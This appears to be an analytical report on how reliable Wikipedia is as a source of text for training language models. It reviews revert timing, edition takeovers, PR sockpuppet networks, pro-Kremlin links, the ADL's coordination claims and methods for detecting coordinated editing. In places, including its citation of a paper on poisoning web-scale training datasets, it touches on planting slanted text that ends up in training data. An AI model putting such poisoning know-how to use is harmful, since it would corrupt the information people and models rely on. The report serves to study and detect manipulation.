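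If the local newspaper has a poor rating, the sentence about the poisoning of the river will probably be removed, whether or not it is true. If the rating is good, the second editor needs a published source that contradicts the story, and a letter from the company's chemist is not enough. A rating therefore settles in advance many disputes that editors would otherwise have to argue article by article. Anyone who wants to influence how a whole subject is covered, honestly or not, has more to gain from taking part in the discussion of a newspaper's rating than from editing any single article.

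The main strength of relying on published sources is that people who disagree about nearly everything can still agree on what a newspaper printed. But Wikipedia then repeats the mistakes of the press. Five newspapers that reprint the same agency report look like five sources, but they contain only one piece of reporting, so the extra copies add no independent evidence.

Source ratings also do little to prevent selective coverage. An editor can add five accurate, well-sourced paragraphs about the company's accidents and none about its safety record without breaking any sourcing rule. Others can object that the article is out of proportion, but to show what a fair proportion would be, they need to know what else has been published on the subject.

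### How quickly editors undo bad edits

The best-known figure comes from a 2009 study in The Signpost, which put the median time to correct vandalism on the English Wikipedia at four minutes but noted that some subtle vandalism lasted for months or even years. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that about 35% of reverts on the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 came more than 30 minutes after the edit. The researchers identified reverts by typical phrases in editors' comments and assumed that each one undid only the edit immediately before it. This assumption makes correction look faster than it was when a revert also undid earlier edits. Planting errors and timing their correction would be more accurate, but the researchers rejected this method as unethical.

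*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reports that Wikipedia tagged 16,381 article edits by new users as reverted, and that 12,666 of them (77%) were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers had undone 1,375 of those edits themselves, mostly to fix small mistakes or remove tests, so a quick revert does not always mean that another person checked the text.

A much larger count shows slower reverts, but it includes more than corrections to Wikipedia. xcollazo (2026), writing on Wikimedia's task tracker, went through the history of every Wikimedia project and found 467 million reverted edits. Only 55% of the reverts came within 48 hours, and 13% came after more than a year. The count covers all years, Wikipedia's sister projects and the work of bots, which often undo each other's edits as part of routine maintenance. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated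 Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) found that a bot took a median of 62 days to undo another bot's edit to an article. On the English Wikipedia, the median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Most of those edits were presumably fine when the first bot made them. The 30 projects where reverts most often fell in a later month than the edit were all editions of Wiktionary, a dictionary. They make up less than 1% of xcollazo's total, so they don't explain the result, but they do show that a slow revert isn't necessarily a slow correction.

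All four figures leave out errors that nobody has found. They are also a poor guide to the state of the text at any given moment, for which the mean duration matters much more than the median. Imagine 100 bad edits a day, of which editors undo 95 after four minutes and the other five after a year. The median is four minutes. The average number of errors present at any moment is the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts:

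- for the quick kind, 95 × 4/1,440, or about a quarter of one error;
- for the slow kind, 5 × 365, or 1,825 errors.

Almost all the bad edits in a copy of the site taken at a random moment would be ones that take a long time to correct, even if volunteers catch 95% of bad edits within minutes. The median correction time of four minutes should therefore give little reassurance to a developer using such a copy.

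### Errors that look like good edits

The best-known error that Wikipedia was slow to correct is a 2005 hoax, which stood for about four months. An anonymous user wrote that people had suspected the American journalist John Seigenthaler of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. The claim was false and unsourced, and somebody who knew the subject could have removed it immediately. Slant is harder to remove because a slanted article may contain no false sentences.

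*Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) studied editing on US politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential election, using statistical models and a manual reading of more than 1,700 edits. Both the number of edits and their "revert risk" (a model's estimate of the chance that somebody will undo an edit) rose sharply around major political events. Republicans' pages, especially Donald Trump's, had more edits and a higher revert risk than Democrats'. A page that attracts more vandals would show the same pattern, so this isn't evidence that editors treated Republicans unfairly.

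Editors dealt quickly with high-risk edits, while lower-risk problematic content could stay up for long periods. This may be partly true by construction, because a revert-risk score predicts which edits editors will undo. It is still a reason not to treat a low score as a sign of quality. Formisano and colleagues classed only about 1% of the 1,700 edits they read as overt misinformation. That low share is encouraging about crude falsehoods, at least on some of Wikipedia's most closely watched pages. The misinformation more often involved biased language than factual errors, but this finding is less certain because it rests on only about 17 edits.

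An older experiment, *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, avoided the ethical problem of planting errors by adding true positive and negative facts, with citations, to the pages of sitting US senators. Across four studies, editors removed the negative facts more often and sooner. A similar test on the pages of recently retired and dead senators found no such difference. The researchers suggest some innocent explanations, such as editors applying the rules on living people more strictly to politicians in office. Whatever the cause, editors selectively deleted relevant, accurate and well-sourced material, so a revert is weak evidence that an edit was wrong. Fast removal of vandalism also doesn't show that accurate but unflattering facts will stay on a page.

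How people edit can also help to identify vandals. *VEWS* (2015), a system for spotting vandals early, relied partly on their tendency to edit faster than other users and discuss their edits much less often. When users returned to a page where somebody had reverted them, 90% of the ordinary users' new edits survived, compared with 32% of the vandals'. These differences help to catch careless or hurried people, but an editor with an agenda will resemble the ordinary users if they work slowly, answer politely on the talk page and reword the text after each objection.

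Such an editor also benefits from how long it takes to challenge a slanted paragraph. A patroller recognises an obscenity in a second, but to answer a slanted paragraph with six footnotes, somebody has to read the six sources, find out what they leave out, and keep arguing for as long as the other side does. When a discussion is deadlocked, the article usually keeps its earlier wording, which can help either side. A deadlock will probably keep the river sentence out if the second editor objects on the day it appears, but will probably keep it in if nobody objects until a year later. A slanted paragraph therefore becomes harder to remove if it goes unnoticed for long enough.

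Most comparisons of Wikipedia with other reference works are old. In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent reviewers 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors in total. Britannica called the study "fatally flawed", partly because some reviewers had seen only excerpts or compilations of its articles and *Nature* had not checked their judgements. *Nature* stood by the result. Two years later the German magazine *c't* compared articles in four digital encyclopedias and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals.

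These tests made a good case that an open encyclopedia could come close to a professional one, which many people had doubted. But they are a weak basis for trusting today's articles, because nearly all of them have changed since. The choice of subjects also matters. The rules on sources probably work best for science articles, because the published literature largely agrees and few people have a motive to slant an entry on a chemical element. A comparison of 42 articles on companies, politicians or border disputes might have had quite different results.

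### Smaller editions have fewer people to do this work

Most of the evidence so far comes from the English edition, which has by far the most volunteers. Roughly 40,000 people make at least five edits to it in a typical month. It had 1,181 administrators in March 2019, and Vaseva and Müller-Birn counted 154 people who could change its filters. According to xcollazo's data, the English Wikipedia received 174,012 edits on one day in March 2026, while the French, also one of the larger editions, received 28,632.

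Wikimedia Phabricator describes a "long tail" of Wikipedias with very few active administrators or patrollers. Volunteers who monitor dozens or hundreds of editions at once do much of the anti-vandalism work there. They can recognise a blanked page or a string of nonsense in almost any language, but most of them could not read the language well enough to notice a well-written paragraph that misrepresents a local politician. A request for comment also helps little when only a few people are available to answer it.

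Software has narrowed the gap between large and small editions in dealing with crude vandalism. When Wikimedia staff checked, only nine editions had developed their own bots to revert vandalism automatically. The Foundation has since built Automoderator, a shared tool that reverts edits with a high revert-risk score, partly because running their own bots doesn't work for small editions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inside Automoderator*. Each community chooses the score at which the tool reverts an edit. A threshold of 0.65 corresponds to an error rate of about 10% and one of 0.87 to about 1%, according to estimates on Wikimedia Phabricator. A small community has good reason to want the lower threshold because it has few people to catch the vandalism the tool misses, but it also has few people to notice the tool's mistakes.

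The editions also differ in their rules. The Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* points out that the roughly 300 communities set most of their own policies. A source that English editors have deprecated may therefore be acceptable elsewhere. Some editions show a new edit to readers only after a trusted user has reviewed it. Others have suffered governance capture. Having many editors doesn't guarantee reliability either. *A preliminary approach to knowledge integrity risk assessment in Wikipedia projects* (2021) treats a lack of geographical diversity among editors as a separate risk. A hundred editors who all live in one country may have read the same newspapers about a war with its neighbour.

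Even the English edition has less spare volunteer capacity than it used to. Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* draws on two decades of moderation records and reports that the encyclopedia has kept growing while its number of volunteers has not, and that the number of administrators has fallen. Moderators now appear to put the quality of the text ahead of recruiting and keeping new volunteers. That probably protects articles in the short run, but it could later leave more of them without anyone who knows the subject well enough to notice a polite, well-sourced distortion.

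## Documented editing campaigns and what became of them

### Takeovers of whole editions

Patrollers and watchlists could do little to protect Croatian Wikipedia because its own administrators were distorting it. A small group with far-right views controlled the edition from about 2011 to 2020. According to The Insider's *Wiki Wars*, they praised the Ustasha regime, which governed Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany, and justified the Holocaust. When other editors objected, the group reverted their changes and blocked them.

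The problems were public by 2013, when Croatia's education minister urged school and university students not to use Croatian Wikipedia. But the Wikimedia Foundation didn't publish an outside expert's assessment until 2021. It concluded that the group had deliberately distorted articles, recruited sympathisers, banned dissenters and manipulated elections. Several administrators lost their powers, but the articles they had shaped over nearly a decade stayed up until volunteers rewrote them.

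The academics Kharazian, Starbird and Hill compared the Croatian edition with Serbian Wikipedia, which is of similar size and age and faced similar threats, but largely escaped being taken over. They interviewed people in both communities and identified three features that had left the Croatian edition exposed. Nationalists saw it as a valuable target, its early administrators made it hard for others to become administrators, and its members relied more on personal relationships than on formal procedures. A comparison of two editions can't show which of these mattered most. But anyone can look up how many administrators an edition has and whether its written rules let other editors remove them.

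The case also shows a limit of judging an article by its history. A developer who saw a quiet talk page on Croatian Wikipedia in 2015 might have assumed that editors agreed, when administrators had blocked the people who disagreed.

In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation permanently banned seven mainland Chinese users from all its sites. It also removed administrator access and other privileges from 12 users and warned 12 about canvassing in elections, Hong Kong Free Press reported. Including these seven, it had banned only 93 people in this way since 2012. It had been investigating Wikimedians of Mainland China, an unrecognised group of almost 300 users. Someone in the group's chat had suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the city's national security police.

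Maggie Dennis, a vice president of the Foundation, said the group had infiltrated positions with access to personal information and that some users had been "physically harmed" as a result, but she gave no details. The group replied that the accusations lacked evidence, that nobody had heard its side before the bans, and that the Foundation had ignored the political motives of those who complained. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the Foundation's evidence.

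Dennis gave safety and fair elections as the reasons for the bans, not false articles. The bans are therefore weak evidence that anyone had distorted the Chinese text, and they did not correct any of it. One Hong Kong editor expected a backlog because so many active administrators had gone.

One of three smaller cases The Insider describes is Chechen Wikipedia, which supporters of Chechen independence controlled from its creation. Their articles flattered militants and insulted the region's pro-Kremlin leader. The Foundation replaced the administrators in 2013. The articles are now neutral, but they are short and have lost some information. The one on the First Chechen War is little more than a chronology.

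For about a year, 24 users of Russian Wikipedia coordinated edits about the Armenian-Azerbaijani conflict through a private mailing list, until an Armenian joined the list and passed the messages to the edition's arbitration committee. Pro-Kremlin editors dominated political subjects there from about 2014 to 2021, and some of them sat on the committee that should have restrained them. The Wikimedia Foundation banned their leader in 2021. Most of this account comes from one anonymous editor who opposed the pro-Kremlin group, so it may be one-sided.

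### Links to pro-Kremlin sites

The Pravda network, whose false claims some chatbots have repeated, is also cited on Wikipedia. DFRLab, the digital forensics unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to the network. They found 1,907 links to 162 of its sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (March 2025). Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia 580, together 79% of the total. The English edition had 133.

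Editors added the links much faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. DFRLab treats this as part of a strategy, and infers "coordinated content dissemination" from biographies that overlap across languages. But volunteers often translate articles from one edition into another and copy the footnotes, which would produce the same overlap. DFRLab names no accounts and doesn't show that the same people added links in several places.

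The Ukrainian figures also fit poorly with a Kremlin campaign. Many of the articles with these links covered the war, and some of those documented Russian military losses, an unlikely subject for a pro-Kremlin editor. The links most often led to crimea-news.com, which republishes news about Crimea and was one of the network's early sites. An editor who wanted a source for a minor local event could have found it through a search engine without knowing who ran it.

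Even a link added in good faith can do harm, because it makes a propaganda site look respectable and may bring the site's text into training data. But the 1,907 links measure exposure to the network, not how many people, if any, were working for it.

The same researchers found 153 Community Notes that mentioned the network's sites between late 2023 and early 2025. About 110 of them offered counter-evidence, and about 70 called something fake or fabricated. About 25 addressed the same false story, that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors such as Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie. A few notes cited Pravda pages in support of pro-Kremlin claims, although DFRLab gives no number. Counting links would therefore overstate the network's success on Community Notes, because most of the notes were rebuttals.

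EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, reports a campaign in which editors changed the place of birth in hundreds of biographies of well-known Estonians from "Estonia" to "Estonian SSR, Soviet Union". The change matters because Estonia, the EU and others regard the Soviet annexation as an illegal occupation. EUvsDisinfo also says that administrators locked the article on Kaja Kallas, Estonia's former prime minister, while it contained contested wording.

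It attributes all this to "Kremlin-aligned actors" but identifies no accounts. Some editors may simply believe that a birthplace should be listed under the name it had at the time. Hundreds of identical changes are evidence of persistence, but one person could have made them all in a month.

### Editing for clients and for fame

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* described work by Portland Communications, a large public relations firm. Six former employees said Qatar, a client, had asked for changes to its Wikipedia coverage. Other editors had already caught Portland editing Wikipedia, so the firm hired a middleman. One former employee recalled that the question was how to continue "without getting caught". Portland and Qatar did not respond to the Bureau.

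The edits were subtle. The Bureau found that they qualified bad press about Qatar or buried it under friendlier material, and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. It also found edits made for one of Libya's rival governments and for AGRA, an African farming initiative backed by the Gates Foundation. On AGRA's page, the editors removed criticism and independent evaluations of its work.

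U.S. Right to Know, itself a campaigning group, reports in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* that the Bureau's reporter, Claire Wilmot, identified a network of 26 sockpuppets, which Wikipedia had banned on suspicion of paid editing. Editors reverted the changes to AGRA's page after the violations came to light.

Wikipedia could ban the 26 accounts on the basis of their suspicious edits alone, but former Portland employees revealed the link to the firm and its clients. Without them, the customer would have remained unknown. Agencies whose staff keep quiet presumably do much of this work.

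When Elon Musk used the story to attack Wikipedia in 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism objected that misinformation is hard to publish there. Portland did need a middleman and a network of accounts to make small changes, but clients paid for the service, so presumably they expected enough of the changes to last.

The campaign to promote David Woodard, an American composer and writer, was larger and much less subtle. In 2025 The Signpost traced a network of about 200 accounts and internet addresses that had spread articles about him for roughly a decade. By then the articles existed in 335 languages, more than for any other subject. A volunteer noticed this while checking which subjects had articles in the most languages, and couldn't see why a little-known composer ranked above every country.

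Most of the 335 editions were small and had few people to question whether Woodard belonged in them. After the discovery, volunteers who look after small editions deleted 235 of the articles and local communities deleted another 80, which left 20. This was one of the most thorough clean-ups on record, but also one of the easiest, because every article had the same subject and the software lists all its language versions in one place. Portland's edits were harder to clean up because they were scattered through articles other people had written, and somebody had to judge each edit separately.

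### Israel and the Palestinians

The most contested accusations come from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. The ADL is also a party to the dispute, because Wikipedia's editors rated it a generally unreliable source on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in June 2024. More than 40 Jewish groups asked the Wikimedia Foundation to investigate the decision, but the Foundation declined to override the editors, according to The Times of Israel's *Wikipedia rebuffs Jewish groups’ call to override editors’ move against ADL*.

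In March 2025, ADL's *Editing for Hate* accused 30 editors of working together for years to play up criticism of Israel and play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. It compared them with three other groups of 30: the most active editors of the page on the Gaza war, the most active editors of the page on relations between China and the United States, and a random selection from Wikipedia's 5,000 most active editors. It counted messages in which one member of a group mentioned another, and "tandem" edits, which two members made to the same page within an hour of each other.

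| Group of 30 editors | Messages, past 12 months | Tandem edits, 10 years | Tandem edits, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused by ADL | 1,012 | 71,855 | 19,605 |
| Gaza war page | 234 | 45,925 | 16,063 |
| China–US relations page | 36 | 4,961 | 815 |
| Random active editors | 6 | 486 | 42 |

These figures are much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than they look. ADL picked the 30 editors partly because they edited the same pages at short intervals, then presented the short intervals as a finding, though any group chosen that way would show them.

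The Gaza war group is the fairest comparison, and ADL believes its members were editing honestly. Yet in the last 12 months they made 82% as many tandem edits as the accused group. Over ten years the accused group made 1.6 times as many, but ADL also reports that it was at least twice as active overall. If so, the accused group made fewer tandem edits relative to its total edits. The two groups differ more clearly in their message counts, but people who argue on the same talk pages mention each other constantly, often to complain. The messages were also public, while Wikipedia's rule is against private coordination.

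ADL also found that some of the 30 editors edited for up to eight hours in a day. It asked whether somebody was paying them, but admits that it can't know. Wikipedia has always had volunteers with a lot of spare time, and many of them feel strongly about this subject.

ADL's examples from the articles are more serious. In some, editors removed citations to academic work on suicide attacks and references to reports of sexual violence during Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. In the article on Hamas, an editor moved the sentence on its designation as a terrorist group from the second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. Readers can look up these changes and judge them without accepting ADL's theory about who coordinated with whom.

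Some of the examples don't show lasting damage. In one, an editor deleted a line about Palestinian groups that seek Israel's destruction. In The Forward's *Is Wikipedia a cesspool of antisemitism?*, the historian Shira Klein checked the page's public history and found that editors had discussed the line, reworded it and restored it two days later. Klein argues that ADL treats criticism of Israel as antisemitic and would need to show that articles regularly contradict mainstream scholarship. Klein is not neutral either, and praises Wikipedia's coverage of the war in the same article.

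The Wikimedia Foundation said the report contained "unsupported and problematic claims", according to ABC 17 News. The foundation condemned antisemitism and complained that ADL had not asked it for information that might have eased some of the concerns. It did not offer its own analysis of the 30 accounts.

There is better evidence of private coordination on a smaller scale. Members of a group called Tech for Palestine organised edits in a Discord chat channel. In December 2024, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned one editor from the site, banned another from the topic and took away a third's right to edit restricted pages. The Jerusalem Post reported that the committee found, among other things, that editors had made edits in response to requests outside Wikipedia and had encouraged others to game the rule that reserves these pages for experienced accounts.

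In April 2025 the committee banned two more editors from the site for private coordination, on evidence unrelated to the Discord channel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). It had also reviewed a 244-page dossier on the channel, sent months earlier by an anonymous source. An arbitrator had left the dossier unopened for fear that the download link was malicious. Another arbitrator said somebody had forgotten "a couple emails out of literally thousands". This is understandable for volunteers with full inboxes, but it means the system won't catch every reported campaign.

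In its broader ruling in January 2025, the committee banned eight editors from the topic indefinitely, six critical of Israel and two supportive, and allowed them to appeal after a year. One of the pro-Israel editors also received a suspended ban from the whole site. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) lists non-neutral editing, edit warring and incivility among the faults the committee found. The committee's elected volunteers imposed these bans, although The Insider credits the Foundation with them.

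The committee also created a "balanced editing restriction", which it can impose on individuals. According to *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025), an editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days to pages about the conflict. Administrators don't have to prove a motive to impose it, so it could slow down a campaigner whom nobody can expose, but also an expert who edits mostly about the conflict.

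Both sides were dissatisfied with the ruling. A blogger who has long accused Wikipedia of bias against Israel said the committee had punished the two pro-Israel editors only for the sake of balance. ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, welcomed the bans and demanded that Wikipedia undo the sanctioned editors' work. But the committee had judged only the editors' conduct, which doesn't show whether their edits were accurate.

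In its October 2026 report *Damage Done*, ADL examines the work of the sanctioned editors and complains that nobody has systematically reviewed their edits. It found that 91% of one banned editor's work on six major articles, including "Hamas", "Zionism" and "Gaza war", was still in the text, as reported in Israel National News' *ADL* (2026).

This is partly because Wikipedia's rules let any editor undo what a banned person adds after the ban, but leave earlier edits in place unless somebody objects to their content. The 91% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If 90% of the text that other experienced editors added to the same pages at the same time has survived, the figure shows only that text on these pages tends to last, but if 50% has survived, ADL has found something important. Even then, somebody would have to read the surviving text, because some of it may be accurate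 and unremarkable.

ADL also reports that coordinated activity has fallen by about 95% since its first report, which it connects with scrutiny from Congress and others. The fall may have a simpler explanation, because only eight of the original 30 editors are among the 19 accounts that ADL now considers active. That reduces the number of possible pairs within the original group from 435 to 28, a drop of 94%. If ADL measured coordination by tandem edits within that group, the departures alone could account for nearly the whole fall, even if the remaining eight behaved exactly as before.

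The other 11 accounts are new to ADL's list. ADL says they made the most recent edit on about six in ten of 229 articles. It is wrong to treat that edit as "effectively the page's current text", because the latest edit to a long article may change only a comma. If ADL meant the latest edit by any of the 19 accounts, six in ten is also what chance would produce, since 11 is 58% of 19. ADL's finding that editors defended a sceptical framing of the sexual violence on 7 October through at least 89 reverts is more informative, because it shows that other people repeatedly tried and failed to change the text, though some of the reverts may have been justified.

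There is good evidence that a handful of people broke the rules on private coordination, and that several others, on both sides, behaved badly. ADL has not shown that 30 people ran a joint campaign. Whether the articles are balanced is a separate question, which matters more for a model that learns from them, and ADL's critics have not shown that they are.

### The Holocaust in Poland

Klein had a personal reason to check ADL's work, because it cites Klein's research. In 2023 Klein and Jan Grabowski, a Holocaust historian, published *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*. They examined 25 English Wikipedia articles and nearly 300 of the pages where editors discuss content and complain about one another. They concluded that about half a dozen editors had spent a decade promoting a Polish nationalist version of events. According to Klein, these editors exaggerated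 how much Poles had done to save Jews and blamed Jewish victims.

Grabowski and Klein used different evidence from the ADL. They compared the articles with what historians have established and checked whether the cited works supported the text. This method takes expert knowledge and a lot of time, but it can show that an article is wrong, which counting edits can't. It is less useful for showing that editors acted together, because people with the same convictions will often defend the same sentences without coordinating.

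Editors named in the study published replies in which they denied working together and accused Grabowski and Klein of factual errors and of quoting edits out of context. The editors were defending themselves, but they may still be right, and anyone can check each objection against the public page histories. A Wikipedia article that misstates the history is still wrong even if the study contains a few errors. Such errors would matter more to the charge of intent, which depends on how one reads a long series of individual edits.

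The Arbitration Committee opened a case soon after the study appeared and imposed sanctions in May 2023, again for conduct. A former editor told the Jewish Journal that those responsible had faced "minimal consequences".

Klein objects to ADL presenting the study as one instance of a wider pattern of antisemitic and anti-Israel bias. The articles covered a single subject, and Klein says they can't support conclusions about Wikipedia as a whole. By the same reasoning, they can't show that Wikipedia's other articles on Jewish history are sound.

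### The inquiry in Congress

On 27 August 2025 two Republicans, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chairs one of its subcommittees, opened an inquiry into organised manipulation of Wikipedia. Their letter to the Foundation (House Oversight Committee, 2025) cited ADL's first report and DFRLab's work on the Pravda network. They asked for three things by 10 September: records on possible coordination by foreign states and academic institutions, any analysis of bias concerning Israel, and identifying details, such as names and IP addresses, of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

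Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argued that the First Amendment leaves Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. The request for editors' identities is the most worrying part, because people who fear exposure may stop editing the subjects that most need more editors. Saudi Arabia has sentenced two Wikipedia editors to 32 and eight years in prison, according to The Insider. But investigators can't easily establish that a government is behind a set of accounts without knowing something about who uses them.

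A committee spokesman told JNS in late October 2025 that the Foundation had not handed over everything the committee wanted (*Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials*). The Foundation said it had responded and was in regular contact with the committee's staff. Earlier that month, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, had sent the Foundation a separate letter about ideological bias. Legis1 reports that the Foundation hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby for it in Washington in the second quarter of 2026, and lists the filing at $150,000.

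The inquiry's sponsors will soon lose control of it. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take over the committees, with their subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. The new chairs could continue the inquiry, since the subject has support in both parties. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat, was among some two dozen members of Congress who complained to the Foundation about antisemitism in 2025. But so far the inquiry has added no public evidence about who edits Wikipedia, so citing its existence as confirmation of the reports that prompted it would be a mistake.

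### Comparing the cases

| Case | Duration | Accounts | How it came to light | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian edition | About 2011–2020 | A small group of administrators | Public warnings from 2013, Foundation's assessment in 2021 | Volunteers had to rewrite it |
| Chinese edition | Unclear | 7 banned, 12 stripped of powers, 12 warned | Reports of threats, Foundation's investigation | The sanctions changed none of it |
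| Pravda links | Faster growth from 2022 | Unknown, coordination unproven | Search for links to 162 sites | Unclear |
| Portland | Unclear | 26 sockpuppets | Wikipedia's ban on the accounts, then six former employees | Editors reverted changes to AGRA's page |
| Woodard | About 10 years | About 200, including internet addresses | A volunteer noticed 335 language versions | 20 articles left |
| Private coordination on Israel and Palestine | Months, for the Discord channel | 5 sanctioned | Confidential evidence and a leaked dossier | No systematic review, according to ADL |
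| ADL's accused group | A decade or more, according to ADL | 30 alleged | Timing of edits and counts of messages | 91% of one editor's work remains on six articles |
| Holocaust in Poland | About a decade, according to Grabowski and Klein | About half a dozen alleged | Historians compared articles with scholarship | The sanctions changed none of it |

In several of these cases, outsiders or insiders willing to talk exposed the editing campaign when Wikipedia's ordinary checks had not. The clean-up depended mostly on how easily people could find the affected text. Volunteers could list every article about Woodard in minutes, but nobody has a list of the sentences that a decade of slanted editing left on Croatian Wikipedia.

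The table contains only campaigns that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, so it is not a representative sample of all campaigns. Suppose, for illustration, that ten campaigns used 200 accounts each and 100 used three each. If people discovered 80% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones, we would know of eight large campaigns and five small ones. Those 13 would average 124 accounts, compared with 21 across all 110 campaigns, and we would have missed the other 97.

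The durations in the table are unrepresentative in both directions. Campaigns that patrollers stop on the second day rarely make the news, so the known cases make campaigns look longer than they typically are. But a campaign that nobody has noticed after 15 years isn't in the table either, and it may have done more damage than any that is. The subjects are also skewed towards those that get more scrutiny. Israel has well-funded organisations that watch its coverage and Qatar attracts investigative journalists, while a mining company in a country with a weak press and a small language edition has neither.

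Mistaken accusations can also inflate the count of known campaigns. If the 30 editors on ADL's list were mostly individuals who shared an opinion, it would be wrong to count them as a campaign. The count omits real campaigns and may include false ones, and nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

A partial remedy comes from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching it twice. If two teams searched the same set of articles independently, and found *a* and *b* campaigns with *m* in common, the total would be roughly

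*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If one team found 12 campaigns and the other found 10, with four in common, the estimate would be 30, although the teams would have found only 18 between them. The method assumes that every campaign is equally easy to find. Both teams would tend to find the clumsy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method would also count any false accusation that both teams made, so each case would first need stronger evidence than a shared opinion and a week of heavy editing.

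## Telling an organised campaign from ordinary disagreement

Wikipedia publishes who changed each article, what they changed and when, so anyone can search for accounts that seem to be working together. Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* offers outsiders signs to look for by hand and programs that pick out suspicious pages. The main difficulty is that people who care about the same subject leave much the same traces as a campaign.

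### Signals and their innocent causes

| Signal | What an outsider can compute | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Same accounts on the same pages | Pages that two accounts share, given how many each edits | A common interest, similar watchlists |
| Close timing | Edits made soon after another account's edit to the page | Breaking news, a lively talk page |
| Similar wording | Likeness of the added text or of editors' comments | A shared source, translation, stock phrases |
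| One account dominates the text | Share of the current words that the account added | An expert wrote an article that nobody else wanted to write |
| Sudden change in sources | Websites that appear in or vanish from the footnotes | A new book, a newspaper's changed reliability rating |
| Single-purpose account | Share of the account's edits on one subject | A newcomer, a specialist |

An edit-a-thon, where a group meets to edit together, can produce most of these signals in an afternoon. Participants in a 2026 edit-a-thon on Staten Island worked on articles about local landmarks and history, according to The Signpost (2026). In the edit history, such an event may look like a burst of edits from new accounts with a single interest.

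Timing is a particularly weak signal by itself. *Teams without teams* (2026) uses it to measure ordinary team-like work on Wikipedia, counting an edit as a rapid response if somebody else edited the same article in the previous six hours. ADL's measure of "tandem" edits is nearly the same, but with a shorter window.

One way to test whether news caused a burst of editing is to check whether people with opposing views arrived together. A campaign's accounts should mostly push one way, but an angry social media post can also send a one-sided crowd of honest strangers to a page. Accounts under common control don't always back each other, either. *An Army of Me* (2017) studied pairs of sockpuppets in online discussion communities and found that one supported the other in only 30% of pairs and attacked it in 10%.

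### Grouping edits by meaning

*Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia* (Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the meaning of edits could reveal manipulation. The study, published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, used 13,483 edits by 1,988 editors to about 50 English Wikipedia pages on Ukraine and its war with Russia. Wikipedia had blocked 855 of these editors for reasons ranging from vandalism to sockpuppetry.

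A language model converted the text before and after each change into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The researchers averaged the numbers for each editor, then used a clustering algorithm to find groups of at least five editors with similar averages. The resulting 176 clusters did not separate blocked editors from the rest. Most grouped editors by page or topic. The numbers depended on the sentence around a change as well as the changed words, so two editors fighting over a sentence could easily get similar ones.

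Six clusters were more interesting. In one, eight accounts had edited the article about the war's casualties. Wikipedia had banned four of them for sockpuppetry, and all four belonged to the same person. In another, seven logged-out users from one range of internet addresses kept removing a link to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which Russian-controlled forces shot down in 2014.

These are good leads, but the study gives no error rate, and some of its clusters would look suspicious by chance. Blocked editors made up 43% of the sample. If they had been scattered at random, about 11% of clusters of five and 2% of clusters of ten would still have been at least 80% blocked. Chance alone would therefore produce between 4 and 20 such clusters among the 176, and the study lists 11. The researchers also chose the settings that made clusters most uniform in the reasons for blocking, which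 makes this kind of result more likely.

Blocks are an imperfect guide to manipulation because Wikipedia never catches some manipulators and blocks some people for other reasons, such as rudeness. The reasons administrators give for blocks have also become vaguer over the years, often just "disruption", according to research that The Signpost summarised.

### Comparing overlap with chance

Researchers who use network methods link two accounts that do the same things, such as editing the same pages or citing the same websites. Many of these methods count a shared action only if both accounts took it within a set time, as *Setting the clock* (2026) explains. The researchers then look for tightly linked groups.

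Very active accounts edit many of the same pages by chance. Suppose a subject has 10,000 articles. Two editors who each choose 500 at random will have about 25 in common, while two who each choose 20 will probably have none. Three shared pages would therefore be a good reason to suspect more than chance for the less active pair, but not for the more active one.

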